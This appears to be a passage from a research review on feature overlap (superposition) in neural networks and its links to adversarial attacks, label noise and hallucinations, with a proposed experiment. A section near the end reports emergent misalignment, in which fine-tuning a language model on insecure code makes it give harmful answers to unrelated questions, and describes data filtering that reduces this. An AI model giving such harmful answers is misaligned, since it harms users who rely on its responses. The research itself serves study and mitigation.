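The alternatives barely reduced performance when labels were clean and improved it greatly when most labels were wrong. They also helped with noisy test images, more so as noise increased. When the researchers fine-tuned the whole network on only 10% of the images, the non-negative method gained 3.9 percentage points.

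These gains don't require less interference inside the network, because the SAE leaves the network unchanged. The SAE also can't add information about the image, so its advantage must come from presenting the same information in a form that makes a classifier less likely to learn the wrong labels.

Zhang and colleagues explain the gains with an example in which a network has one dimension to represent two properties. One network stores x₁, the other stores x₁ − x₂, and the label indicates which property is larger. They score each network by how far apart the two classes are relative to their spread. The network that overlaps the properties, storing x₁ − x₂, scores higher on clean labels but loses its lead once 25% of the labels are wrong. This score can be misleading. The sign of x₁ − x₂ always gives the right answer, apart from ties, and with enough data it remains the best rule as long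 as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. The best threshold on x₁ alone is right only about 76% of the time. The example may help explain why noisy labels make learning harder, but it doesn't show that storing one property is more reliable.

The researchers also fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B-Chat with a method that keeps many of the values inside each weight update at zero. After training on a sentiment task, the model scored 3.5 on a measure of harmful answers, compared with 7.9 after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.8 before fine-tuning. After training on general instructions, the two methods hardly differed, at 6.0 and 6.1. The researchers measured how many values were zero but not whether features overlapped less.

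A model that tolerates random noise can still be vulnerable to attacks, because an attacker chooses the most damaging change. Shi and colleagues point to this difference in Stevinson and colleagues' transformers with a narrow layer. The transformers' tolerance of corrupted images rose and fell with their accuracy on clean ones, but their resistance to attacks stayed low at every width of that layer.

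### More neurons for the same number of weights

Widening a network usually adds weights, which could improve it for reasons other than reduced interference. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, avoided this problem by splitting each neuron into several that each receive a different part of its inputs. They then removed the smallest weights to keep the total number constant, and trained the original and split networks for the same length of time.

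In one task, the network had to determine whether any of eight groups of four variables was completely "on". A network with eight neurons was right 78.7% of the time. Splitting each neuron in two raised accuracy to 99.4% when the researchers kept each group together, and to 88.7% when they divided the inputs at random. Random splitting helps because a neuron then seldom receives all eight variables from two groups, so the groups no longer compete for it. But it can also separate a group's variables so that no neuron receives all four. With 32 variables and eight neurons, this would happen to roughly 40% of the groups, which may explain why random splitting did less well than keeping groups together.

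The method also improved classifiers that used CLIP's representations of CIFAR-100 images:

| Neurons before splitting | Original accuracy | After random splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7% | 51.3% |
| 8 | 57.8% | 65.9% |
| 16 | 69.7% | 72.8% |
| 32 | 76.4% | 77.1% |
| 128 | 79.2% | 79.3% |

The weight vectors of different neurons overlapped less after splitting, and in the synthetic tasks accuracy rose most where overlap fell most. Extra neurons also give the classifier more dimensions in which to separate 100 classes, which would help even without interference. As a control, Kong and colleagues built networks with the same numbers of neurons and weights but let the split neurons share inputs. These networks generally did worse, so the number of neurons doesn't explain the whole gain.

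These gains are in accuracy on ordinary inputs, and they nearly vanish in the widest classifiers. They probably depend on width relative to the task. With 40 classes, the gain fell from 0.8 to 0.15 points as the number of neurons rose from 10 to 25, but with 25 neurons and 100 classes it was still 0.9 points. If large models are also wide relative to their tasks, splitting their neurons would improve accuracy very little.

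### Wider or deeper networks

The same distinction matters for large models, which usually learn more features as they get wider. Suppose the number of features n and the width m both grow fourfold, while the number of active features k stays the same. The standard deviation of ordinary interference, √(k/m), halves, consistent with the 1/m scaling law for its squared error, but the attacker's gain, √(n/m), does not change. A larger model could therefore be more reliable in normal use without being harder to attack.

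Critics of the superposition account sometimes cite comparisons of network shapes. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness (2022)* found that deep, narrow image classifiers were more robust than shallow, wide ones of comparable size. The critics argue that superposition predicts the opposite, because a narrow layer must hold more information per neuron. Others reply that it makes no such prediction, since two networks with the same features and number of neurons should have similar amounts of superposition.

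A deep, narrow network may have more or less interference than a shallow, wide one with the same number of weights, depending on how its features are spread across layers. The number of weights between two layers grows with the square of the width, so halving the width allows four times as many layers and twice as many neurons in total. If each layer holds only the features it needs, the deeper network may be less crowded. If features persist from layer to layer, as the connections in residual networks allow, each layer of the narrower network is more crowded. Extra layers also provide more opportunities to filter out interference. Without measurements of feature overlap in these networks, their robustness is weak evidence for or against interference as a cause of adversarial vulnerability.

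### The costs and benefits of adversarial training

Adversarial training offers the best-established protection against attacks of any method discussed here, but it slows training and usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs. A ten-step PGD attack adds ten forward and backward passes before the one that updates the weights, so each training step takes about eleven times as much compute as in ordinary training. Milder versions of the method recover only part of the lost accuracy.

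If the attacker's gain is √(n/m), lower interference can make the required change to the input four times as large only if the network represents a sixteenth as many features per dimension. Crawford and colleagues found about a fourfold increase in the required change on CIFAR-10. The largest fall in effective features that Bereska and colleagues reported was 60%, which would make the required change only 1.6 times as large, and in some of their networks the number of features rose. The two studies used different networks, and effective features are only a proxy for n, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the added robustness had another source, such as dropping brittle patterns or making earlier layers less sensitive.

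The robustness may also come from a better arrangement of the overlaps between features, as Gorton and Lewis conjectured for their small synthetic networks. One could test this by giving an ordinary network the same overlaps as a robust one and measuring how much of the robustness it gains.

### Removing the cause instead of the overlap

Some unwanted associations can be reduced without changing how features overlap. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025), who trained a classifier to predict people's professions from data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. In the language model Pythia-70M, a person read descriptions of the 67 SAE features that influenced the classifier and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy for the group the classifier served worst rose from 24% to 76%, while switching off 55 random features had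 no effect. In Gemma-2-2B, the same procedure raised that accuracy from 18% to 50%.

The spurious association came from the training data, so making the features for gender and profession orthogonal would not have determined which one the classifier used. The method requires someone who can recognise the irrelevant features.

Filtering the training data is another option. Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. According to Shi and colleagues, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) attribute this to feature overlap, because strengthening one feature also strengthens others with similar directions. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2 2B on a mix of secure and insecure code, removing the half of the examples closest to toxic features reduced the number of misaligned answers from 87 to 57. Removing a random half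 produced a smaller drop.

A filter based on a language model's judgement worked about as well. Training examples close to toxic features probably also resemble toxic text in meaning. The experiment therefore supports using feature geometry to find harmful data, but it doesn't show that a lack of dimensions caused the problem.

### Errors of ignorance

A network can always reduce interference by storing fewer features, but then it can't represent the features it drops. The earlier example of a layer that stores 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, with 20 features active at once, illustrates this trade-off.

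| Change to the layer | False readings per input | Active features it can't represent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 |
| Drop a random half of the features | 0.01 | 10 |
| Drop the rarest half, with 1% of all activity | 10 | 0.2 |
| Double the width | 0.03 | 0 |

Dropping features at random removes almost all the false readings but leaves the layer unable to detect half of the features in the input. Dropping rare features loses much less on a typical input, but it only halves the false readings, because the common features that cause most of the interference remain. That reduction comes mainly from having half as many absent features to misread. A model that dropped its rare features would lose rare facts and still have considerable interference.

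Adversarial training led Elimadi's synthetic networks to drop all 70 weak features, an extreme version of this tradeoff. Elimadi leaves open whether one can reduce the mixing of features in a controlled way without losing important ones.

A language model's errors from missing knowledge can look the same as its errors from interference between features. If training has rewarded the model for guessing, as Kalai and colleagues describe, it may give a false answer when asked about a fact it no longer represents. Removing features could then increase hallucinations about rare facts while reducing those about common ones, and an overall error rate could hide both changes.

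The trade-off isn't always severe. When Kaplan and colleagues trained their model with self-distillation, it kept most of its old facts and learned nearly all the new ones, without any extra width.

### The missing experiment

Nobody has yet shown that lowering overlap in a full-size model makes it more reliable when everything else stays the same. Shi and colleagues ask whether this is possible at fixed capacity without harming task performance. They note that the best existing control, in which Stevinson and colleagues gave every class its own dimension, changed the network's capacity as well as the overlap.

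In a suitable experiment, researchers would train several copies of a model on the same data, with the same width and number of weights, but penalise overlap between features to different degrees. They would compare copies with equal accuracy on ordinary tasks, since a weaker model is often easier to attack. They would also have to check that the copies store about the same number of features. Otherwise, a copy might seem to have less interference only because it stores fewer features.

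If the number of features and the width are fixed, the average squared overlap can't fall below the Welch limit. The experiment would therefore have to reduce the large overlaps that exceed this limit, or change which features overlap. Penalising overlaps between unrelated features in some copies of the model and between related features in others would help distinguish the effects of crowding from those of similarity. The copies within each group would also need different random starting weights, because arbitrary overlaps should change with the weights.

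Measuring the result is also difficult. Elhage and colleagues' measure of features per dimension, which adds up squared weights, would be unsuitable for many classifiers because, in a network with ReLUs and no biases, doubling a layer's weights quadruples the measure without changing any prediction. Cosines between feature directions avoid that problem. Researchers should estimate those directions with an SAE that played no part in training, because a model trained around one SAE might store information in ways that SAE doesn't capture.

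Attacks and false statements should be tested separately. The attack tests would measure how large an input change PGD needs to cause an error, and whether successful changes follow the remaining overlaps between features. The tests for false statements would include questions about common and rare facts, with wrong answers counted separately from refusals. If interference contributes to false statements, reducing overlap should reduce errors on facts that the model knows well, especially on inputs that activate many features. More refusals or wrong answers about rare facts would indicate that the model had lost knowledge.

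A first test that needs less compute could use the Gemma models from *Superposition Without Interference?*. They differ in the strength of the overlap penalty but have similar accuracy in maths, and training each one took about a day on four GPUs. Researchers could attack the vectors that represent the words, and then test the models on factual questions. The conclusions would be limited because the penalty affects only one layer and the model with the least overlap also uses the fewest features.
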